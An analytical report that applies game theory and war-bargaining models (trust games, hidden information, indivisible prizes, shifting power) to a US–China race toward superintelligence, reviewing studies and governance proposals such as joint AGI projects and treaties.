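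Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both promise to speed up for good if either does. Suppose also that the expected harm is 1, as in the version that was a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, and that speeding up and holding back earn the same until AGI arrives. A country that breaks away benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the chance of that arrival is 10 per cent per round, the advantage is worth 0.18, much less than the harm of 1 that the country brings on itself. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

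Repeating the game does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

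*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle. The companies can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed.

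The companies give up growth at a rate of 0.5 if they keep pace with each other. A company that slows down alone gives it up at a rate of 1, because its rival keeps advancing. The companies race if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace are stable, and above 1, constant racing is no longer stable. This model is built quite differently from that of Roussel and colleagues, but both models have a range where rivals race, a range where they show restraint, and a trust game in between.

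The companies in this model care only about lost profits, so they would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research also helps, because a company that moves no faster than the research gives up less speed. This partly offsets the fact that safety research narrows the bargaining range.

In Tan's model, by contrast, the prospect of a catastrophe that would harm both rivals deters neither. Tan attributes the difference to when the game begins. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose before a race has started, whereas Tan's rivals are already racing and each assumes that the other will deploy its AI. Waiting then leads either to domination by the rival or to a disaster that the rival causes, so the size of the disaster gives neither a reason to wait. Abraham and colleagues also find that a country should speed up if its rival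 does, so they and Tan disagree about whether the rival might still stop.

### Why the same facts give different games

All these authors accept that speed brings both an advantage and danger. Their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about what happens when only one side stops. Abraham and colleagues assume that stopping alone makes nobody safer, so no amount of harm would justify it. Roussel and colleagues give the side that stops some chance of winning safely, so stopping alone is justified if the harm is large enough.

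The models also differ in what happens when both sides stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins in the end, and the other has to live with the result. Katzke and Futerman assume that nobody builds superintelligence and both countries remain secure. Their assumption makes mutual restraint much more attractive to a state that mainly fears defeat.

### Do the arguments for racing defeat themselves?

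People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly grant supporters of racing some of their main premises and argue that racing is still a mistake.

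A system able to overwhelm every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up. Such a leap would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. They also expect a race to raise the risk of war and warn that whoever controlled the winning system could overthrow democracy at home.

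This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be powerful enough to defeat China but treats the danger of losing control as minor. However, it does not show that the race is a trust game. Katzke and Futerman say each country would hold back if it expected the other to, as long as the dangers of building superintelligence were not negligible. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the harm must also exceed the temptation, and a decisive advantage increases both.

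Their conclusion also depends on states wanting only to survive. Suppose survival is worth 1, and both extinction and domination by a rival are worth 0. If nobody builds superintelligence, each country gets 1. A country that builds it alone gets 1 only if nothing goes wrong, so even a tiny risk is a reason to stop when the other side stops. But if dominating the world is worth 1.5 to a government, it will stop only if the risk is above a third. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", a goal that goes beyond survival. A leader who expects to control the system may also care little about the danger to democracy.

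They also argue that a trust game needs only imperfect checks of the other side's compliance, but their own example suggests otherwise. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. Since the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence, whereas their payoff table, once corrected, requires only 11 per cent confidence. In that table, mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing, so how much doubt a deal could withstand depends on whether governments consider racing that dangerous.

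## Does hidden information keep AI rivals from agreeing?

The calculations so far assume that both sides know the payoffs and each other's chances of winning. Real governments have to guess at a rival's progress, and the rival often has reason to mislead them. The two sides can therefore fail to reach a deal even when the bargaining range is wide.

### Making an offer to a rival of unknown strength

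Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A knows whether its chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.7, but B doesn't, and B can make one offer. If A is weak, it expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the prize from war, and if it is strong, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

If B offers 0.56, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.44. If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If B thinks A is weak with probability q, B can expect 0.68q + 0.24(1 − q) from the low offer, which is more than 0.44 once q passes about 45 per cent. So if B puts q at 60 per cent, it will make the low offer and run a 40 per cent risk of war. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer makes war less likely but leaves B with less if A accepts.

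A strong A would like to warn B that it is strong. But a weak A would give the same warning, since that could raise its share from 0.32 to 0.56, so B has no reason to believe the warning.

The same reasoning applies to racing. In the first worked case of the racing model, where the bargaining range is 0.30 wide, B gambles on the low offer once it thinks A is more than about 53 per cent likely to be weak. In the case with a range of only 0.05, the threshold is 14 per cent. B has less to lose from a refusal when a deal would save little, so hidden information is most likely to prevent deals that are only slightly better than racing.

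If its offer is refused, B can raise it later, as Britain and France did with Germany in the 1930s, when they made one concession after another, hoping to find the smallest that would satisfy Hitler. But in an AI race, the two sides keep racing while they negotiate.

### What outsiders can see

Satellite images show where a rival's data centers are and roughly how much computing power they could hold, but not which algorithms run inside or how capable the resulting models are. A missile force is easier to judge, because a rival can count the missiles.

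Public products are also a poor guide to a rival's capabilities. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Outsiders get only glimpses of these models, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Rivals can infer that the model is at least good enough to produce that proof, but not how much better it is or how Anthropic built it.

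Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden models make restraint harder to sustain. They suppose that a company's progress stays secret for a fixed time before it deploys the model. A company that abandons restraint can use that time to build a lead before its rival responds. In their earlier example, both racing and restraint were stable when the rate of disaster was between 0.5 and 1. With secrecy, restraint in that range survives only if the delay is short enough. By their formula, with a constant rate of disaster and the discount rate from their examples, restraint can survive a delay about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above 1, it can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a company with a secret head start.

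### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A side that is behind may want to look strong. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) recalls Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In their account, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four when it discovered the mistake in 1961, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

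South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb, but other governments did not realize how far its program had advanced, and their response was moderate.

An AI developer may have reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to hide it. A company might exaggerate to attract investors or to convince competitors that they can't catch up. It might also hide a breakthrough, because competitors who learn that something is possible will try harder to match it. A government might want to look strong when negotiating its share of a deal and weak when it fears sabotage. Rivals who understand these motives will discount boasts and won't find silence reassuring.

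One side can also enter a race it would otherwise have avoided because it does not know how much progress its rival has made. The United States pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### When both sides have the same evidence

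Two governments could share every test result and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has yet built superintelligence. Among people who know the unreleased models, Mills found some who think the problems of controlling them are fixable and others who want the companies to stop training new models entirely. They disagree despite knowing far more than the public does, though they may not all have seen the same tests. Rendall and colleagues expect even people who try to act responsibly to differ about what is safe.

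Experts also disagree about timing. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. They disagreed even though the technology's recent progress was largely public.

Such a disagreement can eliminate a bargaining range. In the second case of the racing model, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning and a deal left 0.80 to divide. If A puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and B puts it at 8 per cent, A expects 0.56 from racing and B expects 0.27. Together they want at least 0.83, which is more than a deal can provide. If A came to share B's estimate, there would be a range 0.08 wide. Asking A to disclose more wouldn't change A's estimate, because A has hidden nothing. B would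 have to persuade A to read the evidence differently, or the two would need new experiments that both accepted as a fair test.

A government may also hide how afraid it is. If B thought the risk was only 1 per cent, it would expect 0.37 from racing, so its fear lowers the share it would settle for by 0.10. B therefore has reason to seem calm while it bargains over terms. In a trust game, B has reason to show its fear, because A is more likely to stop if it believes that B fears a catastrophe too.

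Formal models of AI races mostly leave such differences out. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity, though they expect different beliefs about it to affect whether a pause is rational. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how the risk grows as the technology advances.

### Does openness make a race safer?

Kreps argues that ambiguity is the main danger. States that can't tell what a rival has or intends will assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962, through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long, ambiguous approach to AGI would give rivals many chances to misjudge each other. Kreps therefore thinks fast development could be safer than slow, provided governments and companies can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, computing use and similar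 signs. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to their moves.

Most of the benefit in this argument comes from openness, and Kreps assumes a moderate amount of it. Speed may reduce that openness. Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. By 2025, companies typically gave outside testers only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. Kreps also concedes that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

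If both sides did share their information, a race could become more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), the technical report behind their 2016 article, compares how teams behave when they know different amounts about one another. As before, a team can raise its score by cutting safety. The table applies the report's formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it values that success half as much as its own.

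| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if teams know neither capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is a risky team only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy may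 make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. A side that sees it is far behind competes less, and a side that is only slightly behind gains little by cutting corners if a small improvement hardly changes its chances. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the race. In one case they plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this happens once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

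Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more as it becomes clearer how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Once the US government could forecast how long the work would take, it spent far more on speed and relatively less on safety. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would help most early in development and could become dangerous near the end of it.

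Disclosure can also alarm a rival that had underestimated its opponent. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. A government that discovered a rival was close to superintelligence might even consider an attack.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as an example of public knowledge that two rivals are close, and South Africa as an example of a small gap that stayed secret. These cases illustrate their model more than they test it, and South Africa fits badly because it was far behind both superpowers. A side that learns it is behind also may not give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes players who made less safe choices when they fell behind, although this result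 came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race.

The rivals in these race models can't offer each other a deal. But in the one-offer example, B would avoid war if it could see A's strength, because it would know how much to offer. Openness about capabilities is therefore safer when rivals are negotiating than when each is only deciding how fast to go.

### When talk can stop a race

Two governments may know each other's capabilities and still doubt each other's motives. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show how far such doubt can spread. In their model, each government almost certainly prefers that neither side arms, but there is a small chance it would arm whatever the other did.

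Suppose that being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 10 and being the only one armed brings a benefit of 0.4. Each government knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only the 5 per cent of possible governments with a cost below 0.4 would arm even if sure that their rival would not. But a government that sees a 5 per cent chance of facing one of these will arm too if its own cost is below 0.88, which brings the share that arm to 11 per cent. That higher risk leads more governments to arm, and the share rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and then to everyone. Both sides are then certain to arm, although each would probably have stayed unarmed if it had been sure that its rival would too.

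The spiral needs plenty of uncertainty. It stops partway if governments with low costs are rare enough, and it usually doesn't start if everyone knows what one side wants. In the example, a government whose cost was known to be above 0.88 would hold back, and its rival could safely do the same.

Talk can help even when neither side can prove what it wants. Baliga and Sjöström find an outcome in which not every government calls itself peaceful, so the claim carries some information. Governments with an intermediate cost of arming care most about matching the other side's choice, so they send a tough message that makes that choice predictable. Both sides hold back if both send tough messages, and both arm if only one does. The most aggressive governments claim to be peaceful and then arm. But when both messages are peaceful, each government knows the other isn't one of the intermediate ones,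 so it has less to fear, and the truly peaceful governments hold back.

In the example, talking raises the chance that neither side arms from zero to 44 per cent. If being the only one armed were worth 0.01 instead of 0.4, the chance would rise to 85 per cent. As that value approaches zero, so does the chance of an arms race. However, it is always possible that both sides ignore what the other says.

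Talk does not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so it can help AI rivals only if they are in a trust game. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. These statements might reassure companies that would slow down if the others did, but a company that meant to race would have good reason to say the same.

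Britain's dealings with Germany show both risks. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a pause in warship building for 1913, and Germany took a hard line. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, but did not intend to keep the agreement.

### Rivals who would fight with full knowledge

Powell objects that accounts based on private information usually assume that two fully informed sides would settle, which makes long conflicts hard to explain. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, yet after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve well. An AI race that continued long after both sides had an accurate picture of each other would also need another explanation.

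The assumption also leads to an odd account of how the Second World War began. In the simple bargaining model, Britain should have conceded whatever Hitler required once it knew his demands. British officials were unsure of his aims in 1938, and some thought he might stop after taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. When he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain of what he wanted, and war became more likely. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would probably have fought even without uncertainty, because the most Britain would concede in the long run was less than the least Hitler would accept.

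## Is being first to superintelligence a prize that cannot be shared?

Two rivals who know everything about each other can still fail to agree if what they both want cannot be divided. Only one country can be the first to build superintelligence. If coming first brought only a few months of extra sales, the runner-up would soon have the same technology, and money could make up the difference. But if it brought lasting dominance, the loser would keep only what the winner allowed. Rendall and colleagues list this as a danger of racing, since at most one party could win and it might not be the United States.

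In the costly lottery with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.48 of the prize from fighting and B expects 0.32, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. If the whole prize has to go to one side, the other gets nothing and would rather fight. Indivisibility could therefore explain a race between rivals who hide nothing from each other.

### What the winner would get

Being first to superintelligence would bring several benefits, some much easier to share than others. Income is the easiest, because governments can divide money in any proportion through company shares, taxes or direct payments. Access to the models is also easy to share, since an owner can let others use a model without losing the use of it. The owner can also limit that access, for example by letting foreign users query the model but not copy it. But whoever runs the computers can cut off other users'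 access.

Military advantage is relative, so two countries cannot both be superior, but this alone does not make it indivisible. States often divide territory, even though more for one side means less for the other, and two countries can likewise settle for military parity or a modest gap. A modest gap cannot last, however, if any small lead quickly grows into complete superiority.

Status is harder to share, although two countries could be first together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) distinguishes wants that enough wealth can satisfy from "positional" ones, which depend on having more than others. If superintelligence opened up the resources of space, an investor with 10 solar systems could meet almost any personal need as well as one with 1,000 galaxies. But a government that wanted to outrank its rival would still be dissatisfied with the smaller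 share.

Both countries can have full security from domination, so it does not need to be divided. Neither can dominate the other if nobody builds superintelligence, or if neither controls it alone. So a race between two governments that mainly fear defeat is not a fight over an indivisible prize. The case for indivisibility is strongest when at least one government wants supremacy for its own sake.

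### Paying the side that comes second

Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, partly because states can add money or other issues to a deal. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

The same method can work when only part of the prize is indivisible. Suppose that dominance, which only one side can have, makes up 0.4 of the prize and money makes up the other 0.6. A could take the dominance and 0.15 in money, for a total of 0.55, and leave B with 0.45 in money. Both would prefer this to fighting. Such a deal is possible only if the money is worth at least 0.32, the least that B would accept, so dominance can make up no more than 0.68 of the prize.

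The payments also have to continue after A becomes dominant. If A could then take the money back, B would give it little weight, however large the sum. The Louisiana Purchase did not have this problem, because owning the territory did not give the United States the power to recover the price from France.

Governments could also trade concessions on other issues, such as tariffs or access to chips. But Fearon notes that domestic politics can make such trades hard. Nationalism made it harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to exchange territory than it had been for earlier rulers. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries went to war that year.

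### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell goes further and argues that a deal exists even when the prize is indivisible and nobody can pay compensation. War allocates the prize by chance and destroys part of it. The two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing.

| | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.80 |
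| A draw with the same odds | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The odds in the draw don't have to match those of the war. Any draw that gives A between a 48 and a 68 per cent chance of winning the prize is better for both sides than fighting. These limits are the same as in the original bargaining range, but the two sides are now dividing the chances of winning instead of the prize itself.

The argument also covers leaders who enjoy gambling, whom Fearon had to exclude. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give such a leader the same gamble without the destruction.

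As with any division of the prize, the two sides would still have to agree roughly on the odds.

Powell's proof applies only partly to an AI race, because the draw itself loses no value, but building more slowly afterward delays the benefits of AI. Suppose the winner of a draw may build superintelligence carefully while the loser stops. In the first case of the racing model, the draw is worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, compared with 0.39 and 0.21 from racing. In the second case, where racing is fairly safe and delay loses significant value, the draw is worth 0.48 and 0.32, compared with 0.56 and 0.37 from racing, so both sides would rather race whether or not they could divide the prize.

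Even if both sides favor the draw beforehand, the loser must then choose between accepting nothing and fighting, which has an expected value of 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. Neither side has reason to honor a loss, and each knows this about the other before the draw. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute. Two companies can save legal fees by going to an arbitrator, but only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling or take the case to court afterwards. States have no court to enforce the result, so Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem and recognizes two basic explanations for war instead of three.

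A sufficiently dangerous race would give the loser a reason to keep its word. In the first case of the racing model, B's expected result from racing falls below zero once a catastrophe is more than 3.1 times as bad as the prize is good, and A's does once it is more than 4.9 times as bad. Above 4.9, both sides would rather come away with nothing than restart the race. This assumes that losing the race is worth zero. A government that expected the winner to enslave or destroy it would have to fear catastrophe much more before it gave up.

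Taking turns, which Fearon also suggests, would be less useful. If the first country to build superintelligence gained lasting dominance, the other might never get its turn.

### Making sure that nobody wins alone

Several proposals would avoid choosing a winner by putting superintelligence under joint control or by stopping everyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty of the second kind. A technical body would maintain limits on AI research, development and deployment, under an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, so neither country could use it to get ahead of the other.

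In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organization Forethought proposes a joint project modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and later superintelligence, and members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project.

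The plan divides ownership as follows:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, half of it in equal amounts and half by population.
- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, while companies would get profits but no votes. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, and so could any four founders acting together.

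The plan also tries to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the computing power would be abroad, and every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unlocking them would require six of the nine founders to agree.

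These safeguards mostly protect America's allies. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes Washington would not accept that. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, the founders would have 67 per cent of the shares, just enough for a two-thirds majority. China would have no shutdown switch or part of the weights. It would get income, limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The plan shares the parts of the prize that are easiest to divide, but China's security would depend on the promise. Forethought lists as a drawback that China would be less likely to join this project than one led by the United Nations.

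Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also does not claim that the satellite organization is a clearly better model than the alternatives.

Bostrom would rely on ordinary share ownership instead of a new treaty organization. In one version, a single American company would lead the development of AGI, and foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares. Each country's holdings might be limited to about 20 per cent. Some shares could carry one vote each and others 1,000, so a rival could receive a large part of the profits without much control. Investors in Beijing would lose money if anyone sabotaged the company, and Washington would find it harder to confiscate their shares if some data centers were abroad.

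Bostrom concedes that China might still build its own AGI, even if it had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect its property. Washington could restrict sales of the best models on security grounds, and dividends would not make up for losing access to them. For now, Bostrom expects shared ownership to make rivals' efforts somewhat smaller or less urgent at most. It might persuade them to stop if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

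Other plans offer a share of the benefits mainly to countries that are not close to winning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes sharing AI resources and technology as a way to persuade such countries to sign. One proposal would also have certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These incentives could bring more countries into an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but they are weaker for a government that thinks it could win the whole prize.

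### Can rhetoric make a prize indivisible?

Some political scientists argue that whether people can divide something depends less on the thing itself than on how they talk about it. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that politicians justify their claims to territory in whatever way wins them support. Some justifications build ties between the two camps, so that each can see the other's claim as legitimate. Others appeal to one camp and alienate the other. Leaders who rely on the second kind can become trapped in positions that leave no room for the other side's claim, even if they adopted those positions only for advantage. Goddard argues that Ulster became indivisible this way, as politicians competed for support over Ireland's right to govern itself.

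Sacred sites are a harder case. On the web page *holy places*, Ron Hassner argues that they are indivisible because of what believers experience there, and that groups can share them only where they matter least. Time can have a similar effect on other territory. Hassner's *The Path to Intractability* argues that the longer a dispute lasts, the more people see the land as a single whole with clear boundaries and the harder it becomes to find a substitute for it.

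Powell replies that states may well bargain harder over some issues than others, but that a draw would still be better than a war. This assumes that leaders lose nothing by agreeing to a draw. Suppose each leader has promised total victory and would lose support worth 0.12 by accepting anything less. A's leader would then need 0.60 and B's would need 0.44, together more than the whole prize. B's leader would also reject the draw, because B's 0.40 would be worth only 0.28 to that leader, less than the 0.32 from fighting. Rhetoric can therefore block a deal by making leaders lose support at home if they compromise, much as Fearon suggested for the Spanish throne. If only A's leader had made the promise, a range of acceptable deals 0.08 wide would remain.

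American officials describe AI as a prize for one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's aim of "global AI dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

But Goddard's argument requires two sides with incompatible claims, and China has not clearly made a matching one in public. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. American policy does not fully match the rhetoric either. The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it thought every Chinese gain brought the US closer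 to total defeat. AI also lacks the clear boundaries that Hassner finds in entrenched disputes, since people do not agree on what would count as winning.

The language could still harden if China began to respond in kind. *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard 2009) shows that such a process can be reversed, but not that the reversal is quick. Ulster went through almost a century of conflict, in which 3,624 people died, before its prospects for peace began to improve in 1998.

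Taiwan may be harder to bargain over than AI. In a guest post quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard lists it with Jerusalem, Northern Ireland and Kashmir as territory that seems indivisible. Taiwan also makes most of the world's AI chips, so it would be hard to leave out of negotiations. The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that Taiwan complicates the plan, and Forethought excludes it from the founding members to make China more likely to join. Fearon expects that linking a prize to other issues will make it easier to divide, but linking AI to Taiwan could make a deal harder to reach.

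## When does a coming shift in power lead to war?

The commitment problem that prevents sides from settling an indivisible prize by lottery can also prevent a deal over one that is easy to divide, if one side expects to become much stronger soon. The rising side will offer generous terms to avoid an attack while it is weak, but once it is strong it can demand terms that favor it more. The declining side may therefore fight while its chances are still good.

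Fearon argues that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. This can lead to war without either side being greedy or misinformed. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States next, but it would have controlled so much oil that Washington would have had to bargain with it from a weaker position. Fearon reads the Gulf War as an effort to prevent that.

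### A promise the rising side cannot keep

Powell derives the result by extending the costly-lottery model to many periods. A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, much as two states might divide the yearly income from a territory. A, the rising side, would win a war today with probability p and a war in any later period with probability p + Δ, where Δ is the power shift. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, less the fraction d that the fighting destroys. Both sides value a prize in the next period at δ times its value today, where δ is somewhat less than 1.

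Take p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. B decides whether to attack as follows:

1. If B fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping 0.8 in every period. That is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6.
2. If B does not fight, the most A can give it in the current period is the entire prize, worth 1.
3. From the next period on, A could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period by fighting, so it will accept no less. B can keep only the rest.
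4. If the shift is 0.2, A will insist on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, leaving B with 0.60 per period. Counted from today, those later shares are worth 0.9 × 0.60 × 10 = 5.4. With the 1 from the current period, peace is worth 6.4 to B, so B does not attack.
5. If the shift is 0.5, A will insist on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, leaving B with 0.36. Peace is then worth only 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 to B, so B attacks.

Even with the larger shift, both sides would prefer some deals to war. If B got 0.60 of the prize in every period and A got 0.40, B would have 6 in total and A would have 4, compared with the 5.6 and 2.4 they can expect from fighting today. But in the next period A could get 0.64 by force, so it would not go on accepting 0.40, and B knows this.

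In general, B attacks when:

(1 − d)[1 − p + δ(p + Δ)] > 1

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.92 for a shift of 0.2 and about 1.14 for a shift of 0.5. It reaches 1 when the shift is about 0.31.

This is one case of a broader condition. Each side can secure something for itself by force, and whatever remains of the total after both have received that much is the bargaining surplus, the gain from not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. If V is the value of the whole stream, and M with a subscript is what a side can secure by force in a given period, the condition is:

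δM<sub>A</sub>(next period) − M<sub>A</sub>(now) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(now) + M<sub>B</sub>(now)]

In the example, V is 10, A can secure 2.4 and B can secure 5.6, so the surplus is 2. A shift of 0.2 raises what A can secure to 4.0, which is worth 3.6 today, an increase of 1.2. A shift of 0.5 raises it to 6.4, which is worth 5.76 today, an increase of 3.36. Only the second increase exceeds the surplus. Powell shows that the same condition explains some coups and long civil wars, and why politicians who expect to lose office sometimes use bureaucracy to stop their successors from changing a policy.

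In the second step of the calculation, A has already given up everything it has in the current period, but B needs another 1.36 to accept the shift of 0.5 peacefully. If A could borrow 1.36 against its future income and hand it over at once, B would have no reason to attack. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* adds lenders to the bargaining model and finds that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt. Data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support this. The model also suggests that an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likelier, milder one. A could also try to avoid war by giving up some of its coming strength. Chadefaux shows that shifts in power never lead to war in a model where the two sides can negotiate over the sources of their power.

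### Fast shifts and slow ones

A rise in A's power that would cause a war if it happened at once may not cause one if it happens gradually. B can collect large concessions for several periods while A is still growing, and B gives less weight to losses further in the future. The table shows the same rise in A's chance of winning, from 30 to 80 per cent, spread over equal steps.

| Periods the rise takes | Most B can get from peace | What B expects from attacking now | Result |
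|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.60 | War |
| 2 | 4.82 | 5.60 | War |
| 3 | 5.33 | 5.60 | War |
| 4 | 5.80 | 5.60 | Peace |
| 5 | 6.22 | 5.60 | Peace |

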